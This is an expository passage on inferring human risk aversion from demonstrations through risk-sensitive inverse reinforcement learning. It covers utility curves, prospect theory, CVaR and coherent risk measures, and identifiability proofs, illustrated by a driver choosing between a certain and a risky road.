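# Inferring human risk aversion from demonstrations

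## What risk aversion is and how behaviour can show it

Risk aversion is the willingness to accept a worse average outcome in exchange for less variation or a better worst case. People show it when they insure a house, because premiums normally exceed the average payout, or when they take a road that is slower on average because the quicker one sometimes jams. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer both a person's risk aversion and their goals from a record of what they did. It borrows its descriptions of risk from economics, psychology and finance. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which it extends, assumes that people care only about average outcomes.

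### Sequential decisions and the usual assumption

In a sequential decision problem, each action affects later situations. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which is the basis of Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of the field, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It has a set of states (such as the junction a car has reached), a set of actions, and two functions. The reward function r(s, a) scores action a in state s, and the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′ next. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so a ten-minute road has a cost of 10 and a reward of −10.

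A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward collected over one run of the task. Because transitions are random, a single policy produces a whole distribution of returns, good days and bad days. Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

V(s) = max over π of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

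where β, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Risk neutrality sits in the E, which stands for expectation. Two policies with the same average get the same score, however different their worst days.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a learner observes a demonstrator, whom many papers call the expert, and looks for a reward function that would explain the observed actions. Rudolf Kálmán proposed a version called inverse optimal control in 1964, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the idea into machine learning in 2000. IRL is useful for tasks that people can demonstrate but don't know how to specify as a reward function, such as scrambling an egg. The recovered reward can also guide a machine in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, such as a different kitchen.

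People are inconsistent, so most versions allow for noise. A common assumption is that the demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting well. The demonstrator is therefore less likely to pick an action the lower its expected return.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google's researchers learned route preferences from real trips on a road network with 200 million states. Worldwide, the learned rewards reproduced a driver's exact route about 50% of the time, compared with 43% for a hand-designed mix of travel time and penalties. In their model, roads are deterministic and each segment has one predicted travel time, estimated from past traffic, even if the segment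 is usually quick but occasionally very slow.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proved in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that when nothing is random, a demonstrator who dislikes risk acts just like one who does not. Behaviour can therefore reveal an attitude to risk only where outcomes vary by chance, and a learner can infer that attitude only if its model includes this variation.

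### A driver with two roads

Suppose a driver can choose between two roads to work. Road A always takes 10 minutes. Road B takes 5 minutes with probability 0.9 and 45 minutes with probability 0.1, so its average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9 minutes. A risk-neutral driver chooses B.

Now suppose that the driver takes A on most mornings. Ordinary IRL has trouble explaining this, because under the exponential noise rule a risk-neutral driver would take A only about 27% of the time, since 1/(1 + e) is roughly 0.27. Adding noise moves that figure towards 50% but never past it. The learner therefore has to change the reward, by putting a penalty of more than a minute on some feature of B, such as its surface, scenery or name. This penalty fits the data but is wrong, so if the learner were offered a new road C with the same rare jam and none of B's other features, it would take the gamble that the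 driver had been refusing.

Lazzati and Metelli call this misspecification and argue for describing the demonstrator's attitude to risk separately from the reward for the task. There are several ways to describe that attitude.

### Curved utility

The oldest model is expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an axiomatic basis in the 1940s. A utility function U converts each return G into its value to the person, who maximises expected utility, E[U(G)], instead of expected return, E[G]. If U is linear, the person is risk neutral. If U is concave, meaning that it flattens as returns rise, the person is risk averse, because a loss takes away more value than an equal gain adds. If U is convex, the person is risk seeking.

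For the driver, G is minus the number of minutes. If U(G) = −G², which is concave for negative G, road A has a utility of −100. Road B has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−25) + 0.1 × (−2,025) = −225, the same as a certain journey of 15 minutes. The driver therefore takes A, and would prefer even a certain journey of 14 minutes to B.

The curve applies to the running total, so behaviour depends on history. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble on €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble more readily with €1,000 already in their wallet than with an empty one.

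Expected utility theory has often failed to describe how people choose. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) list decades of experiments that contradict it. They also cite Matthew Rabin's theorem that, under expected utility, even slight risk aversion over moderate stakes implies absurdly strong risk aversion over large ones. This is a concern for any attempt to learn caution from everyday choices and apply it to disasters.

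### Distorted probabilities and prospect theory

A model can also represent risk aversion by changing the weights on probabilities instead of the values of outcomes. A distortion function h takes a probability and returns a weight, with h(0) = 0 and usually h(1) = 1. For a cost Z that is never negative, the distorted cost is the area under h(P(Z ≥ z)) from z = 0 upwards. For road B, this is 5 + 40 × h(0.1), because five minutes are certain and the other forty are added only if there is a jam. Without distortion, h(0.1) = 0.1 and the cost is 9. The driver switches to A once h(0.1) exceeds 0.125, so that a one-in-ten chance counts as more than one in eight. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) use a broader definition in which h can fall as the probability rises. They infer which of several candidate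 functions a person has from noisy answers to two-option questions.

Prospect theory combines distorted odds with a curve for outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, not final wealth, and that they give low probabilities too much weight, which may help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman put numbers on the theory, using choices among money gambles by 25 graduate students. Their value function is

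v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses,

so a loss looms a little more than twice as large as an equal gain. The weight on a losing probability p is p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), with a median δ of 0.69. A 10% chance of loss gets a weight of about 17%.

These are median fits to dollar gambles, but they show how the parts of the theory interact on the two roads. If the driver's reference point is the usual 10 minutes, A is worth 0 and B about −5.8, so A is clearly better. If every minute on the road counts as a loss, the two parts of the theory have opposite effects. The curve for losses flattens out, so the 45th minute hurts less than the 5th, and the driver would take B if they weighted the odds accurately. But the driver gives the jam extra weight, which makes A narrowly better. Without the driver's reference point, a learner can't determine which of these cases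 applies.

The theory also describes people as cautious in some gambles and risk-taking in others. Tversky and Kahneman found a fourfold pattern in 22 of the 25 students, who were cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses but took risks on unlikely gains and likely losses. The median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 like a sure loss of $8, more than the average loss of $5, but treated a 95% chance of losing $100 like a sure loss of $84, less than the average loss of $95. Caution in one kind of gamble poorly predicted caution in another, and Tversky and Kahneman saw no general trait of risk aversion. They added that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities, which include those of catastrophes, or neglect them altogether.

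### Ellsberg's urns

So far the driver has known the odds. People often don't, and they tend to dislike that as well as risk. The classic demonstration is in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. In a standard version, most people choose to draw from the first urn when a red ball pays $10, and most still choose it when the rule changes so that black pays $10 instead.

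No single probability x of drawing red from the second urn is consistent with both choices. Preferring the known urn when red pays means that x is below one half, but preferring the known urn when black pays means that 1 − x is below one half, so x is above one half. A different utility curve can't explain the choices either, because the only outcomes are $10 and nothing.

This pattern is called ambiguity aversion, which means avoiding options whose probabilities are unknown. Ellsberg's explanation was that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst. Suppose someone thinks the share of red in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and judges each bet by its least favourable share. A bet on either colour then has a worst-case average payoff of $4, compared with $5 for the known urn, so preferring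 the known urn for both colours is no longer contradictory.

### Coherent risk measures

Finance researchers approached the same idea differently, through risk measures. A risk measure ρ is a rule that turns an uncertain cost Z into one number, which a person or a bank can use to rank options. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties, or axioms, that a sensible rule should satisfy, and called any rule that satisfies all four "coherent". In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) explain the axioms with a fictional agency that makes a robot's owner deposit ρ(Z) in advance to cover whatever the robot may cost.

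| Axiom | In symbols | For the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that costs less whatever happens needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra charge of c adds exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0 | Scaling every cost, as a change of currency does, scales the deposit |
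| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than two separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails |

Popular measures of risk break these seemingly harmless axioms. One common measure in robotics adds the variance of the cost to its average. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose costs are 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability a quarter, with another whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same four circumstances. The first controller is never worse and sometimes better, but its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second. Minimising this sum therefore selects the inferior controller merely because its costs are less spread out.

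Value at risk, long a standard in banking, has a different flaw. At level α, it is the smallest cost that the outcome exceeds with probability no more than α, so it doesn't reflect how far the outcome can exceed that cost. At α = 0.2, the value at risk of road B is 5 minutes, and it would still be 5 minutes if the jam lasted a week.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this problem. CVaR at level α is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it equals the plain average. Smaller values of α are more cautious, and CVaR approaches the worst case as α approaches zero. CVaR satisfies all four axioms, and in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, adopted it in place of value at risk for judging market risk. The precise definition averages the quantiles of the cost over the top α of the distribution. Papers often give a shorter formula, the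 expected cost given that the cost reaches its (1 − α)-quantile, which holds only for continuous costs. On road B at α = 0.2, the shorter formula would give 9 minutes, the average over all journeys, because the quantile is 5 minutes and every journey takes at least that long.

A theorem from Artzner and colleagues' work describes every coherent measure at once. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, ρ is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set of probability distributions 𝒫 such that

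ρ(Z) = max over q in 𝒫 of Σ q(i) Z(i).

A coherent measure is the highest average cost over a set of candidate probability distributions, called the risk envelope. The easier half of the theorem is that every such measure satisfies the four axioms. Any average satisfies the first three, and so does the largest of several averages. The fourth, subadditivity, holds because the left-hand side uses the same distribution q for both costs, while the right-hand side uses the worst q for each cost separately. The harder half is that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. The measure is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and it equals the worst-case cost if the envelope contains every possible distribution.

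Singh and colleagues chose coherent measures for IRL because of this theorem. It lets them infer someone's attitude to risk by inferring the shape of a set, which can express either caution about known odds or doubt about unknown ones. A coherent measure still differs from a curved utility. Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* that a concave utility captures classical risk aversion, while a convex risk measure captures an aversion to relying on any one model of the odds.

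Majumdar and Pavone want robots to obey two further axioms: diversifying across costs that always rise and fall together offers no benefit, and only the distribution of costs matters. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted mixtures of CVaR at different levels. Each corresponds to a distortion function, which for CVaR itself is h(t) = min(t/α, 1). A mixture of CVaRs is never lower than the average cost, so it cannot describe Tversky and Kahneman's students when they gambled to avoid a likely loss. The axioms were meant as standards for good judgement. Using them to model a demonstrator therefore assumes that the demonstrator has good judgement.

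In a task with several steps, CVaR computed over the whole task can be inconsistent over time. In a two-step example from Majumdar and Pavone, with α = 2/3, a plan's CVaR is unacceptable at the start but acceptable from either state that can follow the first step. Applying a one-step measure repeatedly, working back from the end, removes the inconsistency, but the resulting number is harder to interpret. A learner has to assume either the whole-task measure or the repeated one-step measure before it starts.

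### What the driver's choice reveals

For road B with α of at least 0.1, the worst fraction α of mornings contains all the jams, a share of 0.1, and fills the rest with 5-minute journeys:

CVaR(B) = [0.1 × 45 + (α − 0.1) × 5] / α = 5 + 4/α.

The risk envelope gives the same figure. For CVaR, it contains every distribution in which no outcome's probability exceeds 1/α times its true value. At α = 0.2, the jam's probability can therefore rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5, which gives an average of (5 + 45)/2 = 25 minutes. Road A's CVaR is 10 minutes at every α.

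| α | Highest jam probability in the envelope | CVaR of road B (minutes) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 13 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 25 | A |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45 | A |
| 0.05 | 1 | 45 | A |

The driver's choice of A therefore shows only that α is at most 0.8, and even this assumes that the driver knows the odds and cares only about time. The values of α that fit the behaviour equally well form the feasible set. An observer could shrink this set by varying how long the sure road takes. A driver who prefers a guaranteed 12 minutes to B, but prefers B to a guaranteed 13, must have an α between 0.5 and about 0.57.

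More data can't always narrow the range of α values that fit a driver's choices. A driver who refuses B even when the sure road takes 44 minutes has an α no higher than roughly 0.1. No choice between B and a sure road can narrow that further, because B has a CVaR of 45 for every α from 0.1 down. This is called partial identifiability, which means that even unlimited data leave more than one possible explanation. The worst outcome on offer here happens one morning in ten, so we can't learn from these choices how the driver would weigh a one-in-a-million crash.

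A learner could fill the gap with an assumption, but its conclusions would then depend on that assumption. Positive homogeneity, for example, implies that a driver with α = 0.9 who takes road B would take the same gamble with every cost multiplied by a million, even though the unlucky branch might then mean ruin. Föllmer and Weber regard the property as questionable even in finance, because it implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any size.

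### Learned or designed

The practical question is whether a machine can learn this kind of caution from people, including caution toward disasters those people have never experienced, or whether designers must supply it. Here, "hand-built caution" means that engineers choose a cautious objective, constraint or rule (fixing α at 0.05, for instance) rather than inferring it from people.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a machine can infer people's risk aversion from their behaviour. Proofs establish what a learner could infer from perfect data, both when it knows the demonstrator's goal and when goals and beliefs are uncertain too. In simulations, the experimenter sets the demonstrator's attitude to risk and can then check whether an algorithm finds it. Experiments with drivers and robots use human behaviour instead; Singh and colleagues, for example, fitted their model to ten people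 in a driving simulator. Behavioural studies of gambles, insurance and football help show whether a person has one stable attitude to risk. Tests of language models examine how well systems trained largely on human text handle human attitudes to risk. Work on caution that designers build in by hand shows what they can achieve without demonstrations, but they must still decide whose caution the machine should have.

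## Proofs about learning a risk attitude when the goal is known

Sometimes an observer knows a person's goal but not their attitude to risk. For example, the observer may know that a driver cares only about travel time, but not how the driver weighs a shorter average trip against the risk of a very long one. Lazzati and Metelli call this problem utility learning, and they worked out how much an observer could learn from perfect data. Any limit they found applies at least as strongly when the person's goal and beliefs are also unknown.

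### A demonstrator who keeps count

In their model, a task lasts H steps and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. The demonstrator follows the policy π that maximises

J(π, U) = E[ U( r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ) ],

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards along the way. The observer knows the rewards and the transition probabilities but not U, which can be any continuous, strictly increasing curve with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. Fixing the two ends loses nothing, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no choices.

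Past earnings can therefore change a decision, as in the earlier choice between a sure €50 and a gamble on €150 or nothing. Suppose the gamble pays off 40% of the time and U is the square root of the money in hand. A person with no money values the sure option at √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble at 0.4 × √150 ≈ 4.90, so they refuse the gamble. After earning €1,000, the same person values the sure option at √1,050 ≈ 32.40 and the gamble at 0.4 × √1,150 + 0.6 × √1,000 ≈ 32.54, so they accept it. Economists call this pattern decreasing risk aversion.

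Most IRL methods assume that a demonstrator's action depends only on the current state. If someone gambles when ahead and plays safe when behind, these methods will treat the difference as noise. The loss from ignoring past earnings can be large. Lazzati and Metelli constructed a four-step task in which the best policy that ignores past earnings scores 0.5 below the best policy overall, on a utility scale from 0 to 4.

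The standard remedy is to add the running total to the state. "At this junction after 20 minutes" and "at this junction after 40 minutes" then count as different states. Ordinary planning methods work again, with U(total) as a single reward at the end. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task, so in practice the learner rounds rewards to a grid.

### One choice, many utilities

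The feasible set contains every utility function under which the observed behaviour is optimal:

{ U : J(π, U) = max over π′ of J(π′, U) }.

Lazzati and Metelli show how large it can be with a two-step task in which the demonstrator makes a single choice. These are the chances of each total:

| Action | Total of 1 | Total of 1.5 | Total of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 |
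| a₂ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.40 |

The demonstrator takes a₁. A utility function fits this choice if

0.4 U(1) + 0.5 U(1.5) + 0.1 U(2) ≥ 0.2 U(1) + 0.8 U(1.5).

Since U(2) = 2, the condition simplifies to U(1.5) ≤ (2 + 2U(1))/3. A risk-neutral demonstrator would have U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, which violates the condition. No curve that is concave between 1 and 2 satisfies it either. This is expected because the demonstrator gave up some average return for a chance at the top prize.

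The choice does reveal something, then, but U(1) could still be anywhere between 0 and 2. One curve that fits the choice has U(1) = 0.1 and U(1.5) = 0.2, and another has U(1) = 1.5 and U(1.5) = 1.6. These curves imply different choices between a sure total of 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 2. The toss has an expected utility of 1 under both curves, so it is better than the sure total under the first curve and worse under the second. We can't tell from the original choice which curve is right, because neither action could have produced a total below 1.

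### Why the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity can be harmful because curves in the feasible set can lead to different decisions elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli proved this in four propositions, each by giving a small example.

Proposition 4.1 concerns a change in the dynamics, meaning the odds of each outcome. One action yields a total reward of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, another yields 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, and the demonstrator prefers the first. Any utility curve U fits this preference if U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). The odds of the second action then change, so that it yields 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Two curves that fitted equally well, and that differ only in U(0.75), now predict opposite choices. With U(0.75) = 0.02, the second action has the higher expected utility, at 0.597 against 0.505. With U(0.75) = 0.99, the first has the higher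 expected utility, at 0.7475 against 0.597.

The same thing can happen when the odds stay fixed and the rewards change (Proposition 4.2). The curves may differ only slightly. In the example, they differ only in the utility they give a total of 1, which is 0.9 on one curve and 0.8 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Proposition 4.3, on imitation, bears most directly on caution. A demonstrator can choose a sure 0.5, a 9% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing, or nothing at all, and takes the sure 0.5. One utility curve that fits this choice has U(0.5) = 0.1 and U(1) ≈ 1.11, so the gamble is worth 0.09 × 1.11 ≈ 0.1, exactly as much as the sure 0.5. Another has U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1, so the gamble is worth only 0.099, compared with 1.099 for the sure 0.5. If the second curve is the demonstrator's but the learner infers the first, the learner can accept a 91% chance of nothing without any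 loss according to the curve it inferred, even though that curve explains the demonstrator's refusal perfectly. The learner could avoid this error by copying the demonstrator's actions, but copied actions offer no guidance in a new situation.

Finally, by Proposition 4.4, two curves that fit can assign different values to some other behaviour. If the demonstrator can directly choose a total of 0, 1 or 2 and chooses 2, every increasing curve fits. One may assign a value of 0.1 to a policy that earns 1, and another may assign it 1.1, a difference of half the scale.

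These existence proofs show that a perfect fit can mislead badly, but not how often it will. The examples are deliberately awkward, and a richer task with many different gambles would leave less room for error.

### What it takes to remove the ambiguity

Observing the same person in several environments narrows the feasible set, because the true utility function must fit the behaviour in all of them. By Proposition 4.5, only one utility function remains if the observer sees every optimal policy for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. This result requires a task with at least three states, two actions and two steps.

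The proof relies on an old device from decision theory, the standard gamble. The demonstrator chooses between a sure total and a lottery over a better and a worse one, and the experimenter raises the lottery's chance q of the better total until the demonstrator is willing to take either. At that point, the sure total's utility is the weighted average of the other two. Lazzati and Metelli first find U(1) from three points of indifference:

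U(1.5) = q′ H + (1 − q′) U(1)

U(1) = q″ U(1.5) + (1 − q″) U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q‴ U(1)

These are three equations in three unknowns. In a two-step task, someone who is indifferent at about 0.54, 0.57 and 0.71 has a U(1) of roughly 1.4, compared with 1 for a risk-neutral person, which indicates risk aversion. One more gamble gives the utility of any other total. The calculation needs U(1) because both branches of the lottery share their first reward, so no single lottery can pay H on one branch and 0 on the other.

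No real dataset meets this condition. It requires a continuum of gambles, answered without error by a person whose attitude never changes. The demonstrator must also reveal exact indifference, which a single action can't do. The gambles must also include very bad outcomes, because an observer can work out the utility of a very low total only if the demonstrator has faced lotteries that might end there. Learning the utility of a catastrophe therefore requires somebody to pose lotteries that include it.

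### Two algorithms and fifteen people

With limited data, Lazzati and Metelli replace the yes-or-no question of whether a curve fits with a score. The score is the expected utility that the demonstrator would have been giving up if U were their real curve:

max over π′ of J(π′, U) − J(π, U).

The algorithm CATY-UL tests a proposed curve. In each environment, it computes the best average value of the curve that any policy could achieve, and subtracts the average over the totals that the demonstrator achieved. This gap is zero for every curve in the feasible set. CATY-UL accepts the curve if the gaps sum to less than a chosen tolerance.

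TRACTOR-UL produces its own curve. It starts from an arbitrary one, computes the optimal behaviour under it, and compares the resulting totals with the demonstrator's. It lowers the curve at totals that the computed behaviour reaches more often than the demonstrator did, and raises it at totals that the computed behaviour reaches less often. It then moves to the nearest curve that is increasing and not too steep, and repeats the process.

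Both algorithms come with proofs that a polynomial amount of data is enough. When CATY-UL tests a single curve, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of demonstrations in the bound. For TRACTOR-UL, halving the error multiplies the number by sixteen. But the proofs guarantee only that the learner ends up close to the feasible set, and more data from the same environment doesn't shrink that set.

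Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step game with four levels. Staying put earns €0, €30, €100 or €500 a step, from the lowest level to the highest. Players start on the second-lowest level, so someone who always stays put finishes with €150. Trying to climb a level earns nothing and succeeds a third of the time. A third action, called greedy, earns twice as much as staying put but, above the lowest level, carries a one-in-five risk of falling a level. The participants knew all the odds and stated their choice for 33 combinations of level, step and money earned so far.

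Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that changed with their past earnings. This is evidence against methods that assume people ignore their earnings. It is weaker evidence for any particular utility model, because careless answers also look like dependence on earnings. The participants were a small group who understood the mathematics, and they said what they would choose in a game without playing it.

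If the participants had been risk neutral, their answers would have given up an average of 28% of the best achievable expected utility. The average loss was 13% under a square-root curve, which is risk averse, and 45% under a convex, risk-seeking curve. Mild risk aversion therefore fits best, but the theorems assume exactly optimal answers, which would lose nothing. Two participants' answers fitted all the candidate curves to within about 1%, so an observer could not tell from their answers whether they were risk averse or risk seeking.

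### Choosing the questions

If one environment reveals too little, the learner could pick the next one itself. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) take this approach in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*. They describe risk attitudes as weighted mixtures of CVaR at different levels, and assume that the learner has a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. Each candidate can also have its own cost function, so the learner only has to narrow the goal to a short list beforehand.

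Suppose the list has just two candidates, a driver with α = 0.8 and a more cautious one with α = 0.2, and we offer a choice between two detours. One causes a 20-minute delay on half of all mornings, and the other a 50-minute delay on one morning in ten.

| α | CVaR of frequent short delays (minutes) | CVaR of rare long delays (minutes) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 6.25 | Rare long delays |
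| 0.2 | 20 | 25 | Frequent short delays |

A single answer is enough to tell the two drivers apart. Cheng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an environment that does this exists for any two different candidates on the list. There must be at least three possible costs (here 0, 20 and 50 minutes), because with only two, every candidate would minimise the chance of the larger one. There must also be a limit on how much weight a candidate puts on the worst outcomes. CVaR at any fixed α above zero meets this condition, since it multiplies the weight of the worst cases by 1/α. A candidate that considers only the worst case does not meet it, so the proof doesn't cover that attitude.

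The learner combines many answers by tracking each candidate's regret, the extra risk that the person's choice would carry if that candidate were true. If a driver picks the frequent short delays, the regret is 12.5 − 6.25 = 6.25 minutes for α = 0.8 and zero for α = 0.2. The learner gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−k × total regret), where k sets how fast it learns. Even if the learner chooses the environments at random, the weight on the true candidate approaches 1 with probability one. Cheng and colleagues extended the result to tasks that never end, in which the learner designs the transition probabilities and must also identify how heavily the person discounts the future.

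In simulations with 36 candidate risk attitudes, the learner needed up to 5,000 rounds of random questions. It converged much faster when it chose each environment to separate the two leading candidates as sharply as possible. When the cost function is known, a single choice among L carefully built lotteries can in principle identify which of L attitudes the respondent has, if the respondent can compare that many lotteries without a mistake.

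### Allowing for wrong answers

Those results assume that people always choose according to their risk attitude. Liu and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their model, a person offered two options picks the one they prefer with probability at least P̄, which can be any value above one half. They may sometimes pick the other because they are tired, unsure of their preferences, or close to indifferent. The candidate risk attitudes are distortion functions, including some that penalise spread in both directions.

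Liu and colleagues first proved that a distinguishing question exists for any two distortion functions that are not rescaled copies of each other. A distorted cost is a weighted sum of the cost's quantiles, so if two sets of weights are not proportional, some pattern of changes to the quantiles lowers the distorted cost under one set and raises it under the other. Adding this pattern to a steeply rising baseline gives a valid distribution, and the question is to compare that distribution with the baseline alone. For a finite list of distortion functions, finitely many such questions are enough to tell them apart.

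The learner starts with equal probabilities and updates them after each answer, in the manner of Bayes' rule:

new probability of candidate i ∝ (likelihood of the answer under i) × (old probability of i).

The likelihood takes only two values, depending on whether the candidate predicted the answer. Each answer therefore multiplies the odds of a candidate that predicted it, relative to one that didn't, by e^κ, where κ is the learning rate. At the recommended κ of 0.2, this factor is about 1.22, so a single mistaken answer changes the odds only slightly. Over many questions, the true candidate becomes more probable because it predicts more answers correctly than its rivals. Most questions target the two leading candidates, but with a small probability ε the learner targets a random pair, so that unlucky early answers can't permanently exclude the true candidate.

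The main theorem bounds the probability still left on wrong candidates after m questions. If the list has L candidates and includes the true one, this probability is at most

(L − 1) × exp(−cm + terms of order √(m log m)), with c = (2P̄ − 1) × κ × 2ε / (L(L − 1)),

with whatever confidence short of certainty one asks for. For large m the first term dominates, so the error shrinks exponentially. The constant c can be tiny, however. In one of their simulations there were 19 candidates, ε was 0.01, κ was 0.2 and the simulated person answered correctly 90% of the time. With those numbers and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 1 only after some 200 billion questions. The bound is so loose because it takes credit only for the rare random questions. The simulations went much better, with roughly 100 questions giving a preliminary identification even when the simulated person chose correctly only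 60% of the time. So the proof establishes that noise does not prevent identification in the long run, while the evidence that it works at a practical speed comes from simulation.

### What a finite list assumes away

Both methods need a finite list. Liu and colleagues justify theirs by pointing out that different distortion functions may rank the available options identically, in which case no answer can tell them apart. They add that practitioners often use a few types anyway, such as conservative, moderate and aggressive drivers. Cheng and colleagues say they adopted the list mainly for simplicity. Still, the list is much of what lets these methods single out one answer, which unlimited data could not do in the propositions on utility learning.

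It also limits how much caution the learner can find. Liu and colleagues simulated a person whose attitude was CVaR at α = 0.05, when the most cautious CVaR on the list had α = 0.1. The learner gave α = 0.1 a probability close to 1. They count this as a success because the answer is close to the truth. But the simulated person treats a 5% chance of losing 100, with no loss otherwise, like a certain loss of 100, while the learner would treat it like a certain loss of 50. The high probability doesn't reveal this error, because it only compares the candidates on the list with one another.

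A longer list with smaller gaps would reduce such errors. Cheng and colleagues argue that a well-built finite list can come close to any attitude if losses can't exceed a fixed size. But smaller gaps make neighbouring candidates harder to tell apart. Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on how sharply a question can separate two distortion functions, and this limit is proportional to the square of the distance between them. The remaining error also grows in proportion to the stakes.

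The candidates on these lists are also all distortion functions, and adding €1,000 to both options doesn't change how a distortion function ranks them. So no candidate can describe a person who refuses a gamble when they have no money but accepts it when they have plenty. The choices of ten of Lazzati and Metelli's 15 participants did depend on what they had earned, but a method that picks from a list of distortion functions would still have assigned each of them a risk attitude.

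### From watching to asking

A learner that designs questions, instead of observing what people would have done anyway, needs a person's time and cooperation and must control the situations that person faces. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who wants to learn from safe driving can't choose the transition probabilities freely, because physics constrains how cars move. Answering also takes a lot of effort. In a sample question from Liu and colleagues, the person compares two portfolios, each described by its losses at eleven points of the distribution.

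One advantage of questions over records of ordinary life is that they can include disasters without endangering anyone. To distinguish α = 0.01 from α = 0.001, for example, a question must include an outcome with a probability below one in a hundred, and everyday behaviour offers few clean choices of this sort. But the answer then depends on how someone imagines a very unlikely event, and according to Tversky and Kahneman, people may either greatly overweight such small probabilities or ignore them.

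Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their questions on people. The only human evidence here on whether answers carry over to other decisions comes from Lazzati and Metelli. They also gave their 15 participants eight standard gambles, each offering a choice between a sure sum of €10 to €2,000 and a chance of €5,000. They used the answers to draw a utility curve for each participant, then tested it on that participant's choices in the five-step game. Judged by these personal curves, the participants' choices gave up an average of 22% of the achievable expected utility, compared with 13% when judged by the same square-root curve for everyone. The square-root curve matched the choices better for 12 of the 15 participants. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude to single gambles consistently over several steps, and that the square-root curve may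 happen to suit this particular game.

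## Proofs about separating caution from goals and beliefs

In the proofs so far, the observer knew the demonstrator's goal and usually the odds. In everyday life, an observer can't be sure of either. The driver who takes the more predictable road may be cautious, but may also overestimate how often the other road jams, or dislike traffic jams for more than the time they take.

### Three explanations for one choice

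Let the sure road cost s, and let the risky road cost c on an ordinary day and K on a bad one. K is the felt cost, which may exceed the length of the delay. The driver believes that bad days have probability p, and judges costs by CVaR at level α. If α is at least p, the earlier CVaR formula for road B becomes, in general terms:

CVaR = [pK + (α − p)c] / α = c + p(K − c)/α.

The driver therefore takes the sure road when

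p(K − c)/α > s − c.

The right-hand side is the price of caution, meaning the extra time that the sure road takes on an ordinary day. Belief, felt cost and risk attitude appear only on the left, in a single combination. One choice shows whether that combination is above or below the price, and nothing about its parts. (If α is below p, the CVaR is simply K.)

On the two roads, s = 10 and c = 5, so the combination must exceed 5. With the true odds of 0.1, a felt cost of 45 and α = 1, it is only 4. A change in any one of the three quantities is enough to explain why the driver takes the sure road:

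| Explanation | What it requires | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | α below 0.8 | p = 0.1, K = 45 |
| Pessimism about the odds | p above 0.125 | α = 1, K = 45 |
| Strong dislike of jams | K above 55 | α = 1, p = 0.1 |

Small departures can also add up. With α = 0.9, p = 0.11 and K = 46, the combined value is 5.01, which is just enough.

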